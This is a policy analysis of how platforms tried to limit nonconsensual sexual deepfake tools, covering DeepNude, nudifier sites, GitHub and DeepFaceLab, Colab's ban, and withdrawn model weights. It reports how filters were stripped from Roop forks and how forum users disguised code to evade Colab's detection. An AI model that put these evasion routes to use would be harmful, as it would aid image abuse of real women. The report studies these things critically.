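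In *Automating Image Abuse*, a report for Sensity (formerly Deeptrace), Ajder, Patrini and Cavalli (2020) investigated the bot. They counted the members of seven connected Telegram channels and the images posted there, and used polls open to members in the main channel. By the end of July 2020 the channels had about 100,000 members, though some were probably counted more than once. In one poll, 70% of respondents said they used the bot on private individuals and 16% said celebrities. The respondents may not have been typical, but the pictures in the channels were largely consistent with their answers. Most of the pictures seemed to come from social media or private messages, and a few appeared to show children.

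The report's best-known figure is that about 104,852 women had been targeted. This was a count of the fake nudes posted in the two busiest channels. Some women may appear in several pictures, which would make the true number of women in those channels lower. But the count also leaves out any pictures that users kept to themselves or sent to people who knew the victim. BuzzFeed News' *Thousands Of Women Have No Idea* reported that users had uploaded photographs of more than 680,000 women, a figure that cannot have come from counting public posts. The Sensity figure is best read as the number of known images, and the number of victims was probably higher.

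Ajder and colleagues wrote that an open-source version of DeepNude "likely" provided the bot's core function, though Sensity had no evidence from inside the bot about where its software came from. The timing makes this plausible, because the bot appeared 15 days after Motherboard's article, when working copies of DeepNude were easy to find. A new team would have struggled to collect the photographs, train a model and build a service that quickly. Like DeepNude, the bot worked only on women, but any model trained only on pictures of women would have this limitation.

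Telegram and VK, a Russian social network where the bot was advertised, did not answer Sensity's questions before publication. Sensity later added that Italy's data protection authority had opened an investigation into Telegram. Four years later, Telegram still had nudifying bots. In October 2024, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024), collected news reports of such bots with millions of users.

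### Commercial nudifier websites

Services that sold nudes from a server also appeared early. By September 2019, Ajder and colleagues had found two new websites that advertised an improved DeepNude, at prices from $1 a photograph to $20 for a month's unlimited use. Prices later fell to as little as six cents an image, according to an audit of 20 nudifier websites cited in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026).

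The business grew much larger in 2023. *A Revealing Picture* (2023), by Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted more than 24 million unique visitors to the websites of 34 providers in September 2023. Indicator (2025), a publication that investigates online deception, found that ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. The two totals cannot show whether traffic fell between those dates, because they cover different sets of sites and Graphika counted unique visitors rather than visits. Indicator's comparison shows that the audience held steady in the half-year after MrDeepFakes closed.

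These websites need a constant supply of new customers, many of whom come through large platforms. Indicator (2026) found at least 11,336 advertisements for nudifiers on Meta's platforms from February 2026 onwards. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them and left 1,616 up. Removing an advertisement does not affect people who have already seen it, and these advertisements reached millions of users.

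Meta told Indicator that criminals were changing their tactics to get past its checks. This can explain only part of the failure, because at least 5,909 of the advertisements promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had previously reported to Meta. Checking new advertisements against a list of known nudifiers would have caught about half of the total. Katie Paul, director of the Tech Transparency Project, which investigates technology companies, argues that Meta could block such advertisements before they run but would lose revenue from Chinese resellers.

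Nudifier operators also pay people to promote their apps. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examined six Reddit forums about sexual AI images and found 3,683 posts that mentioned a commercial nudifier. It also found that most of the ten most active promoters shared referral links to more than one app. If one app closes, these promoters can quickly send the same audience to another.

A nudifier website can be shut down, unlike a cracked copy of DeepNude, because its customers never receive the model. But its operators do not want to close it, so pressure has to come from companies that supply it or from governments, some of which have since banned such tools. In Indicator's 2025 sample of ten sites, five used Cloudflare's services and six let visitors log in with a Google account.

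### How much came from the leaked code?

The best-documented reuse of DeepNude took place in the first few weeks. The cracked copies contained the original program and weights, and at least one GitHub project was presented as a reverse-engineered version. The two paid websites of 2019 used DeepNude's name, but they could have been selling a different program under it. The Telegram bot probably used DeepNude's code, judging by its timing, although nobody has published a comparison of the two programs.

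DeepNude's connection to today's nudifiers is weaker still. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) says that open-source models including DeepNude "support" nearly 200 nudifying programs. Ding and Suresh did not examine the programs' code, so this is evidence that the tools do similar things, not that they have a common origin. Graphika attributed the growth in 2023 mainly to open-source diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion, which came from different research and use a different method from DeepNude.

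Cui and colleagues tried to identify the tools behind sexual AI images and videos that users posted on 4chan between late January and early March 2026. They used a commercial detector that guesses which model made each one. It attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model. They had to leave out the 2,363 pictures most like DeepNude's, in which only the clothes had been changed, because the detector often mistakes these for real photographs. The study shows that most of the material came from newer models, but some of the excluded pictures could have come from a descendant of DeepNude.

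Alberto defended the app by saying that "someone else will do it in a year". He had an obvious interest in believing this, but others did have access to the technology. Pix2pix had been public for two years, and The Register noted that researchers at a Brazilian university had built a similar model in 2018 to add bikinis to pictures of naked women. Reversing the direction would have been a modest step for a competent programmer. No comparable app seems to have caught on in those two years, though, so access to the technology did not guarantee that someone else would build one soon.

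The leaked code therefore probably made nudifiers widely available anywhere from a few months to two years earlier than they would otherwise have been. This seriously harmed the women whose pictures circulated on Telegram in 2019 and 2020. The leak probably made much less difference after 2022, when anyone building a nudifier could start from a far better model. Programmers also copied the idea. The Register found some writing their own versions from scratch after studying how the app behaved, which Alberto could not have prevented even by recovering every copy.

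## Face-swap code on GitHub and the computers that run it

When GitHub removed copies of DeepNude in July 2019, it left the main face-swap programs online. The two that people on MrDeepFakes used most were faceswap and DeepFaceLab, both free and open source. Faceswap's developers refused to help anyone make sexual deepfakes, while DeepFaceLab's developers used their GitHub page to send people who wanted to learn the program to MrDeepFakes. GitHub eventually pressured both projects, and in 2022 Google stopped offering free computing for training deepfakes.

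### Two projects with opposite rules

Faceswap was one of the earliest controversial repositories on GitHub, according to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023). Widder and colleagues very probably interviewed members of the same project. They don't name it, but they describe a project that began when someone copied the Reddit program to GitHub and whose developers banned sexual content. That description fits faceswap but not DeepFaceLab.

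The project ran a Discord server and a message board, where more than 500 people were often online at once. Anyone who discussed sexual material on the server faced an immediate ban. In a statement on the GitHub page, the leaders said the software was worth publishing mainly for art, political commentary and learning about AI. They also said they would not support its use for nonconsensual or illegal material.

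DeepFaceLab had no such rule. VICE reported that its GitHub page sent anyone who wanted to learn or help improve the software to MrDeepFakes. Han and colleagues found that DeepFaceLab's creator appeared to have a forum account with a "Developer" badge. Several people who co-wrote the academic paper about the program also seemed to be active members, some with staff roles. The DeepFaceLab paper described visual-effects artists as the program's main users. It acknowledged that people could use deepfakes for harassment and misinformation, but did not directly discuss sexual images.

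Most people who made videos for MrDeepFakes used one of these two programs, and they generally preferred DeepFaceLab. They liked that its developer tolerated pornography, but also that it handled partly hidden faces better, ran on weaker computers and came with more help. Faceswap's refusal to support sexual uses may have pushed some people towards DeepFaceLab, but others would have switched anyway.

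### What the maintainers thought they could control

One of the project's leaders told Widder and colleagues, "We've got very limited control." The project had published its code under the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone use the code for any purpose and requires published modifications to carry the same terms. The leader described the licence as a fixed constraint, although he had helped choose it. By then the project could hardly change it, because doing so would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors.

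The leaders had discussed adding a filter to block pornography. Many members saw no point, since anyone can edit open-source code and "just rip it out again". One leader thought a filter would make things worse, because somebody would publish a fork without it and users would move there, away from the forums where his team could discourage abuse. Another member thought a filter "would stop a lot of people already", even if very good programmers could remove it, because people who wanted to make abusive pornography were mostly not interested in how the software worked.

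That left technical support. Face-swap programs were hard to use, so the leaders thought their best option was to refuse to help people making pornography and ban those who asked for help. This only worked on people who were open about it, and as one leader said of the others, "they're not going to tell us". Another leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the software's crash reports, but he overlooked them because he needed the reports to fix bugs.

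Refusing to help mattered less because other people offered help. Han and colleagues examined 3,256 threads in which MrDeepFakes members asked technical questions. About 81% received a reply, typically within three and a half hours, and people who had joined less than 45 days earlier started 39% of the threads examined. Han and colleagues conclude that denying support is not a viable way to prevent abuse. Their conclusion is convincing for the years when MrDeepFakes was open. Since it closed in May 2025, beginners have had to look for help elsewhere, and nobody seems to have studied how easily they find it.

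The interviews are good evidence of what the maintainers believed, but not of how much abuse their rules prevented. Widder and colleagues conducted only eleven, all from one project, which they chose because it had taken a public position on ethics. Other developers may care much less about ethics.

The project also had a more practical reason to discourage pornography. Its leaders said in interviews that Google had dropped it from search results, Discord had banned some of its members, and GitHub had made the repository visible only to people logged in to GitHub. This confirms that GitHub restricted access, but they didn't say when. The year usually given is 2018, which is plausible because many platforms acted against deepfakes that year.

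To get the login wall removed, a leader worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old discussion threads. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub had made a condition. The wall can't have stopped many determined users, since anyone can open a GitHub account for free. Tucker and colleagues list required logins among the tools GitHub uses to make content less readily available. Here the requirement also gave GitHub leverage, because the leaders wanted ordinary users to find their program. They resented that a rival project, presumably DeepFaceLab, had apparently faced no such restriction even though its GitHub page linked straight to a porn site.

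### GitHub's 2024 rule

In April 2024 GitHub proposed a rule specifically for such software in *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI*. GitHub cited the risk of AI-generated disinformation in a year of major elections and several well-known cases of synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The rule bans software made to produce either one with synthetic media, as well as projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" such use. GitHub modelled it on its malware policy, which lets security researchers publish code that exploits a flaw but forbids anyone to use GitHub to carry out an attack.

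GitHub invited public comments until 20 May. One of the first comments on its *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* asked whether the rule would cover Stable Diffusion and the programs used with it. The commenter pointed out that users often train LoRA adapters of a specific person and can then generate any image of them, including intimate ones, and suggested that the rule would be largely ineffective if GitHub exempted general-purpose tools.

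A GitHub employee confirmed that the exemption covered Stable Diffusion and general-purpose tools made for it, but not tools that were created specifically for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or disinformation, or that encouraged either. The employee expected the rule to limit the availability of "tools configured for harm to a mass audience".

The commenter was right that the exemption leaves one of the main ways of making deepfakes untouched, but GitHub's narrower aim is still reasonable. Someone using a general-purpose image program has to find or train an adapter and learn how to use it, while someone using a ready-made nudifier only has to supply a photograph. Removing the nudifier could therefore stop some casual users, though GitHub did not estimate how many.

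Several people called the rule vague. One asked how often people had to misuse a tool before GitHub would ban it, and what would happen if its developer marketed it as something else, the way shops sell sex toys as massage wands. GitHub replied that it would consider a project's context, including how the developer described its intended use. This doesn't really answer the objection, since a developer can rewrite the description without changing the code.

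Other commenters wanted GitHub to target the finished images, or to leave the matter to governments. One complained that GitHub was being inconsistent, because it had earlier declined to remove software for cheating in online games. Another asked about models with their safeguards removed. GitHub said it would generally allow those for research, but not if the project was specifically for NCII or disinformation.

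GitHub left the wording unchanged, and the rule took effect on 21 May. Tucker and colleagues report that GitHub then removed some projects and gave other developers a chance to edit theirs, but they don't say how many fell into each group. GitHub relies on developers to make changes partly because its tools don't let moderators edit or hide individual files in a repository. If one page contains a forbidden link, moderators have to either persuade the owner to delete it or act against the whole repository.

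### What happened to DeepFaceLab

DeepFaceLab's developer, who goes by iperov, said in the public discussion that GitHub was going to remove his repository in three days. A GitHub employee replied that the company had contacted him in a spirit of cooperation and that he could have more time. GitHub wanted him to remove links to sites that distribute NCII. He protested that his links to MrDeepFakes "only lead to the forum part". This was a weak defence, because people used the forum to learn how to make the videos and to pay others to make them.

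Accounts of what happened next seem to conflict. Han and colleagues write that GitHub disabled the repository in August 2024 for breaking its terms of service. That autumn, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), an American campaign group, celebrated the repository's removal in *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*. But the repository's page, iperov's *DeepFaceLab*, shows that the owner archived it on 13 November 2024. Archiving makes a repository read-only, but people can still view and download it. The page was still public in October 2025.

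All of this can be true if GitHub disabled the repository in August and restored it by mid-November, after iperov had removed the links. A record dated 12 July 2024 from Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, supports this explanation. It lists the repository as already archived and last changed in October 2023, so iperov had apparently not edited the files in the seven weeks after the rule took effect, and the links were probably still there. He would have had to reopen the repository to remove them, and could then have archived it again in November. In October 2025 the page contained no link to MrDeepFakes. Neither GitHub nor iperov seems to have confirmed this sequence.

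If this is right, GitHub got the change it had asked for in May, and the code was back on its site. People who found DeepFaceLab there no longer saw directions to MrDeepFakes, the main place for learning to make sexual deepfakes. That may have put off some beginners, but only for about six months, because MrDeepFakes then closed anyway.

The program was probably easy to obtain even while the repository was down. Its page linked Windows users to file-sharing services outside GitHub for the finished program, and Ecosyste.ms recorded 10,383 forks of the code in July 2024. Most of these were presumably unchanged personal copies, but anyone who wanted the code that September needed only one that worked. It is unclear how many forks GitHub disabled along with the original.

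GitHub also had no power over copies that people had already downloaded, and neither did iperov, DeepFaceLab's developer. *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), a paper on policies against deepfakes, points out that the developer can't see what users do, block any of them or change the software on their computers.

NCOSE called the removal a major victory, partly because it believed people had used DeepFaceLab's code to create 95% of all deepfakes. It gave no source for the figure. DeepFaceLab was the favourite tool on MrDeepFakes, where members linked to its repository 203 times. But by 2024 many people were making sexual deepfakes with nudifiers and image generators, which don't need DeepFaceLab.

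The removal can't have ended work on the published version, since the last change came six months before GitHub proposed the rule. But it may have kept a later version from the public. During the consultation, iperov said he had spent several years on an improved face-replacement method and had intended to publish it, but because of the rule he would offer it only to "VIP customers". He was campaigning against the rule and had reason to exaggerate its harm. If he meant it, though, fewer people got the new method, and researchers who train deepfake detectors couldn't study it.

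### Forks without the filter

The fullest study of the code that deepfake makers used is by Han and colleagues, who collected the posts on MrDeepFakes in October and November 2023. They extracted 936 GitHub links, which led to 141 repositories. For each one, they recorded by hand what the software did, whether it was a fork, whether it permitted sexual content and whether an academic paper accompanied it. A quarter of the repositories, 35, were forks, including 13 of DeepFaceLab and nine of a program called Roop.

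Roop belongs to a newer group of programs that need few pictures of a person, sometimes only one. Its developers included a filter to block sexual images and later abandoned the project. Seven of the nine forks bypassed the filter, and one of those seven also had a graphical interface, which made it easier to use than the original. Members of MrDeepFakes had worked around the protections of three of the nine repositories in this newer group that described themselves as safe for work.

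The faceswap leader who opposed a filter had predicted this. The forks also weaken his more hopeful colleague's case for one. Even if most users can't remove a filter themselves, one programmer can do it and publish the result for everyone.

Han and colleagues counted only forks that someone had posted on a site for sexual deepfakes, where a version with a working filter would have been of little use. The share of all Roop forks that lacked the filter may therefore have been lower than seven in nine. A beginner who found Roop through an ordinary search might well have downloaded the original, and its filter may have stopped them, at least until they learned about the forks.

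Many of the other repositories came from universities and research laboratories. Sixty of the 141 accompanied academic papers. There were 43 such papers, six of them from 2023, the year of the study. One of the oldest papers, from 2001, described a way to match the colours of two pictures. GitHub's rule wouldn't apply to most of this work, which has many legitimate uses. Han and colleagues collected their links before the rule existed, so their counts can't show how many of the repositories GitHub later removed under it.

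### Face images, skill and hardware

Han and colleagues also read 25 guides and tutorial threads on MrDeepFakes, 1,229 posts in all, to find out what made deepfakes difficult to produce. People needed enough pictures of a face, enough skill to run the software and a powerful enough computer.

The guides recommended 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target, covering different angles and expressions. Members freely shared collections they had already made, mostly of celebrities, but new ones were hard to get. Only 8% of the 326 threads requesting a new collection led to a link to the files. This probably gave some protection to people with few pictures online. Programs such as Roop have weakened that protection, although users complained that these programs gave poor results in complicated scenes.

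Lack of skill caused the most discussion. Half of all threads in the forum sections that Han and colleagues examined were requests for help with technical problems. DeepFaceLab's main guide alone had two million views, and its GitHub page carried a warning that the program had no "make everything ok" button. In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), researchers asked university students to try such software. Many of the tools ran only on Windows and needed a suitable graphics card and downloads of up to several gigabytes. The students could make deepfakes, but Han and colleagues note that the results were not very realistic.

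A forum moderator recommended a graphics card with at least 11 or 12 gigabytes of memory and considered anything less too slow or too small. Some members couldn't afford such a card. One wrote that importing it was too expensive, and another worried about the electricity bill from running it day and night.

Hardware differs from the other two because nobody can copy it. Once someone has removed a filter, written a guide or collected pictures, everyone else can copy the result for free, but each user has to pay for computing power unless a company gives it away.

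### Google Colab's ban on deepfake training

Google was giving away computing power through Colab, a service that lets people run programs on Google's computers from a web browser. Users can use spare capacity for free or pay for reliable access to fast graphics cards. Colab was the rented-computing service that MrDeepFakes members discussed most, with 92 links, compared with 26 for the next most discussed. In 2019 a member wrote that a job that took a day on his own graphics card took an hour on Colab.

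In May 2022 Google banned training deepfakes on Colab. According to The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in its own cloud service Colab*, the ban applied to the free version, where Google also prohibited cryptocurrency mining and attacks that flood a website with traffic. The developer of DeepFaceLab did not think Google's motive was ethical, and he may have been right. Training a deepfake can occupy a graphics card for days, and a company worried mainly about abuse would have had little reason to exempt paying customers.

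Over the next month, members of MrDeepFakes reported that Colab kept disconnecting them. They concluded that Google was looking for DeepFaceLab's code, and they soon found ways to disguise it. Some asked others to share further methods only in private messages, so that Google wouldn't learn about them. In July 2024, some users said they could still train on Colab while others reported errors, and Han and colleagues couldn't tell whether these methods still worked.

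Even so, Google was in a stronger position than GitHub. Someone who downloads a program from GitHub can keep using it whatever GitHub does later, but training a deepfake on Colab requires Google's computers every time. Google can improve its detection between sessions, so a workaround may stop working at any moment, perhaps several hours into a job.

Han and colleagues judge that such restrictions "significantly increase the cost of deepfake creation", which may deter people with less money or skill, but do not end abuse. They call this finding anecdotal. It is based on forum posts in which members complained about the ban, discussed other services or considered buying their own graphics cards.

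The posts are decent evidence that face-swapping became more expensive or time-consuming for some people. Anyone who lost free computing and had to buy a card or rent time elsewhere paid more, and those who evaded the ban spent time doing so. But nobody counted how many members used Colab before and after May 2022, so the average increase in expense and effort could be large or trivial. Prices for commissioned videos might have helped show how large it was, since higher costs should eventually raise them. However, most buyers and sellers negotiated in private, and Han and colleagues could not determine whether prices had changed.

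The evidence that people gave up is much weaker. People who lose access and interest seldom post about it, so a study of forum posts will miss most of those the ban stopped. The site's overall figures show no sign of their absence. Video uploads to MrDeepFakes grew strongly after 2021, and public requests for videos more than tripled by November 2023, even though the ban was in force for the last 18 months of that period.

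This growth doesn't prove that the ban failed, because the site might have grown even faster without it. Uploads are also a poor measure of how many beginners gave up, because only 657 users had posted more than 95% of the videos. These committed users probably had their own equipment or could pay for it. The ban could have driven away hundreds of beginners and hardly affected the number of new videos.

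A better test would use the dates on the forum's question threads. If the ban turned beginners away, the number of new members asking how to train a deepfake should have fallen after May 2022, or at least grown more slowly than the number of people watching videos on the site. No one seems to have published that comparison.

Newer tools have also made the restriction less important. A program that can swap a face from a single photograph doesn't need days of training for each new person, so a ban on training hardly affects its users. Customers of commercial nudifiers don't need a graphics card, because the operator's servers do the processing. ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that people were making sexual deepfakes with both commercial services and open-source software. A company trying to cut off computing power today would have to act against the operators of the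 commercial services, who can spread the cost of a server over thousands of customers.

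## Withdrawn model weights: LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Hosts could object to DeepNude because its only function was harmful. General models are harder to object to because most people use them for something harmless. Even so, companies have withdrawn several sets of weights after release or tried to limit who received them. The best-documented examples are LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, and the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5.

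### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case, according to CyberScoop. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the model on 4chan, The Verge reported.

The link led to a torrent, which lets people download parts of a file from others who already have them. No central server holds the file, so Meta could not ask a host to delete it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that copies also appeared on GitHub and Hugging Face. Those companies could respond to takedown requests.

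On 20 March, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository, which seems to have contained a script for downloading the weights, not the weights themselves. GitHub applied the notice to that repository and all its forks, 403 repositories in total. GitHub normally expects copyright owners to check the forks and name the ones that infringe. It makes an exception for networks of more than 100 repositories, and Meta's agent, having looked at only a "representative number" of the forks, had stated that all or most of them infringed.

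One notice naming one address therefore also removed 402 forks, so copyright worked much faster than GitHub's rules on sexual content. But all 403 repositories were in the same fork network. The notice did not cover copies uploaded separately, and it had no effect on the torrent or on files already downloaded. Its legal basis was also open to dispute. Someone on GitHub asked for a draft counterclaim, arguing that nobody can copyright a neural network trained on public data. If courts accept that argument, developers will have little basis for such notices.

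In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop them from passing the weights on, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. In their view, Meta "should have known" that LLaMA would spread.

They were probably right, because the risk grows with every recipient. If each of n people has an independent chance p of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does is

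1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 1,000 recipients independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be more than 99%. The number of recipients and the 0.5% chance are invented for illustration, but they show that Meta could have vetted people quite carefully and still failed to prevent a leak.

The leak's effects are harder to establish. The senators mentioned Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from LLaMA and took down shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca is weak evidence about the leak, since university researchers could apply to Meta for the weights. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) gives a better example, quoting a hobbyist who had the smallest model running by 4 March in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. Other people used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there. The senators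 also discussed fraud and spam, but mostly described what might happen. Any later effect is almost impossible to isolate, because in July 2023 Meta released a better model, Llama 2, to nearly anyone who accepted its licence.

### Why people kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5

Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion, published version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, asked Hugging Face to take it down. In *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, wrote that Stability considered the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive denied any breach, and Stability withdrew the request. One user pointed out that the licence gave everyone an irrevocable right to copy and distribute the model, so neither company could easily recall it.

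Stability released version 2.0 the following month. It left out training pictures to which a detector gave a probability above 0.1 of being sexual or otherwise unsafe. According to Fortune (2022), Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, explained to users in a chat that the company had to stop people from generating either children or pornography. A model that has learned to draw both can combine them, even if no training picture did.

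Many users were angry about Stable Diffusion 2.0. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) reported complaints that the update "nerfs" sexual images and pictures in the style of particular artists. Mostaque blamed the loss of artists' styles, which Stability had not filtered out, on a change in how the model encoded text. That change also made celebrities harder to depict. So 2.0 was worse both for people making sexual deepfakes and for illustrators with no interest in them. Adapters made for 1.5 also did not work with 2.0.

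Such a strict filter probably also discarded many harmless pictures of people. In version 2.1, released that December, Stability raised the threshold to 0.98, according to the model's description on a site run by Microsoft. The filter then removed only pictures that the detector rated as almost certainly explicit.

During the October dispute, a user predicted that restrictions on future versions would "only result in fewer people deciding to upgrade". Nearly two years later, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with more than six million downloads in a month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024).

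That doesn't mean most of its users wanted pornography. If 2.0 had been clearly better at everything else, it might have drawn most of them away, leaving fewer people to maintain tools and adapters for the old model. But people who did want sexual images had no reason to switch while 1.5 was free and easy to find. They could also alter the new model. The Decoder reported that Mostaque told critics they could fine-tune 2.0 on sexual content. A safer successor can still change what casual users get by default, but only if they choose it over the old model.

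### Runway deletes its copy

In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, an index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, contained links to child sexual abuse material. The organisation behind LAION took the index down and published a cleaned version the following August. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models".

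Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models and code that nobody was actively maintaining, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why the model was still public. The timing suggests that such questions prompted or at least hastened the deletion, but Runway did not say so. Hugging Face told IEEE Spectrum that it had not removed the model.

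A mirror was on Hugging Face by 7 September, nine days after the deletion. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* describes it as a mirror of the deprecated page. Hugging Face showed 2.98 million downloads of the mirror in a month about four months later, 3.77 million in spring 2025 and 2.36 million in autumn 2025. This one mirror was therefore getting roughly 40 to 60% as many downloads as the official page had before.

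Those figures are a poor guide to how many people stopped using the model. Programs can download it automatically, so one busy server may generate thousands of downloads. The same account mirrors a version of 1.5 that fills in parts of a picture, and that version's monthly downloads went from 559,000 to 3.31 million and back down to 476,000. It is unlikely that millions of people started and stopped using it within a few months. Some of the main model's lost downloads may also have come from automated systems that still pointed to the deleted address.

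The mirror's download count also leaves out people who used other copies. IEEE Spectrum found Stable Diffusion 1.5 still available on Civitai, along with hundreds of models derived from it. A Civitai spokesperson said the site would remove 1.5 only if there was evidence of misuse. Some users would also have moved to newer image generators by 2025 even if Runway had done nothing. The deletion may have reduced use somewhat, but the download counts can't show by how much.

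The deletion was mostly a nuisance for newcomers. In 2025 a user called aki0327 asked for help on Hugging Face's forum because the old address no longer worked, and a reply gave the mirror's address. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still on the same well-known site under nearly the same name, so people looking for it, unlike those looking for DeepNude in July 2019, did not have to risk malware or pay a stranger.

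Stability's official Hugging Face pages for the filtered versions, 2.0 and 2.1, later disappeared too, apparently without a public explanation. Unofficial copies remained, but these versions also became harder to find.

### Hugging Face blocks GPT-4chan

Runway could delete only its own page, but Hugging Face can refuse to host a model. It first had to decide whether to do so in June 2022, over GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI research, had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model, on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan board known for racism and other hate speech. His bots then used the model to write over 30,000 posts on the board.

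Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied to KCramer in *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's page, calling the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but saying the company would keep the model up because it could be useful for research. The page had to carry clear warnings, and visitors could no longer try the model in their browsers. After more objections, Hugging Face rushed out a feature that limited access, and soon blocked downloads completely.

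By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient (2022). When a researcher in the discussion could no longer get the files, another user replied with links to copies on GitHub and the Internet Archive. Others posted links on Reddit, Twitter and Hacker News. Copies were clearly still available after the block, but nobody seems to have tracked how long they stayed up or how many people used them.

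Kilcher had challenged critics to name a harm that someone could not already cause with GPT-J or another public model. His argument concerned marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools allow. Andrey Kurenkov, writing in The Gradient, answered that GPT-4chan saved people the work of training a model to produce abuse. Both had a point. After the block, newcomers who couldn't find a copy had to train the model themselves, but a competent programmer could do so because GPT-J and the 4chan posts were still public.

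### Microsoft's withdrawals in 2025 and 2026

On 25 August 2025 Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that turns text into long, natural-sounding speech, and published the weights of the largest version a day later. It deleted those weights and the code on 4 September. A programmer posted backups of both the same day, according to *VibeVoice* (2025), a page on PyPI, which distributes Python software. Other people could install the copied code with the usual tools.

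Microsoft said in *VibeVoice* (2025) that people had used the model "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not describe the misuse. In an earlier version of the statement, it promised to keep the code offline until it was confident that such misuse was "no longer possible". No developer can guarantee that once other people have the weights. Microsoft also left a smaller version of the model on Hugging Face. In 2026, Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* still offered a copy of the large version that someone had uploaded on the day Microsoft deleted it.

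According to Microsoft's *Mage*, the company released the image generator Mage-Flow on 22 July 2026. Microsoft took it off Hugging Face by about the end of the month, apparently without giving a reason. M-vdBerg then posted an unmodified copy (*Mage-Flow*) and offered to remove it if a rights holder asked. The original licence lets anyone redistribute the model, so Microsoft would have little basis for the kind of copyright notice it could send over stolen code.

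### File size, hardware and fingerprints

The models differed greatly in size and in how long they were public. Sizes marked "about" are estimates that assume two bytes per parameter.

| Model | Size of a copy | Time public before removal | Hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4chan | About 12 GB | Less than three weeks | A graphics card with roughly 16 GB of memory |
| LLaMA | About 14 GB for the smallest model, 130 GB for the largest | 17 days from the leak to the GitHub notice | About 22 GB of graphics memory for the smallest, in an early test |
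| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.5 GB | 22 months | An ordinary gaming computer |
| VibeVoice, largest version | At least 14 GB | Nine days | More memory than Google Colab's free graphics cards had |
| Mage-Flow | About 8 GB for the main network | About a week | 18 to 20 GB of graphics memory |

People copied models even when the files were large or the withdrawal was quick. Someone had saved VibeVoice within nine days, and volunteers shared all four sizes of LLaMA, about 236 gigabytes by the same estimate. Hardware requirements were probably a bigger obstacle for casual users, at least at first. But they did little to limit the use of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model in this group most closely linked to sexual images, because it was also the smallest and easiest to run.

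Hosts could do more about exact copies than they have so far. If Hugging Face decided to exclude a model, it could find many mirrors by matching file hashes. M-vdBerg published the hashes of the copied Mage-Flow files. But people often convert weights to smaller formats to run them on cheaper computers, and a converted file has a different hash. Daily News, which gathers AI news from other sites, reported in *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face* that converted versions of Mage-Flow were still online after Microsoft removed the originals.

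## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people

Until May 2025, Civitai was the easiest place to find an adapter for depicting a particular real person. That month the site banned all models of real people, then deleted at least 50,000 of them. By July, users had reuploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

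### Two counts from before the ban

Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of every model that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. The team treated all of them as deepfake models because an early check had shown that models with this tag were almost always meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people. Four in five also carried the tag "LoRA".

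The team's finding that 96% of deepfake models depict women comes from a different, smaller set. Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" (a newer open-weight image generator) in their names. They excluded models with few downloads and read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349, of which about 2,080 depicted a real person. Nobody has classified the whole "Celebrity" list by gender, but 97 of its 100 most downloaded models depicted women and one depicted a man, so the 96% figure is probably about right for that list too.

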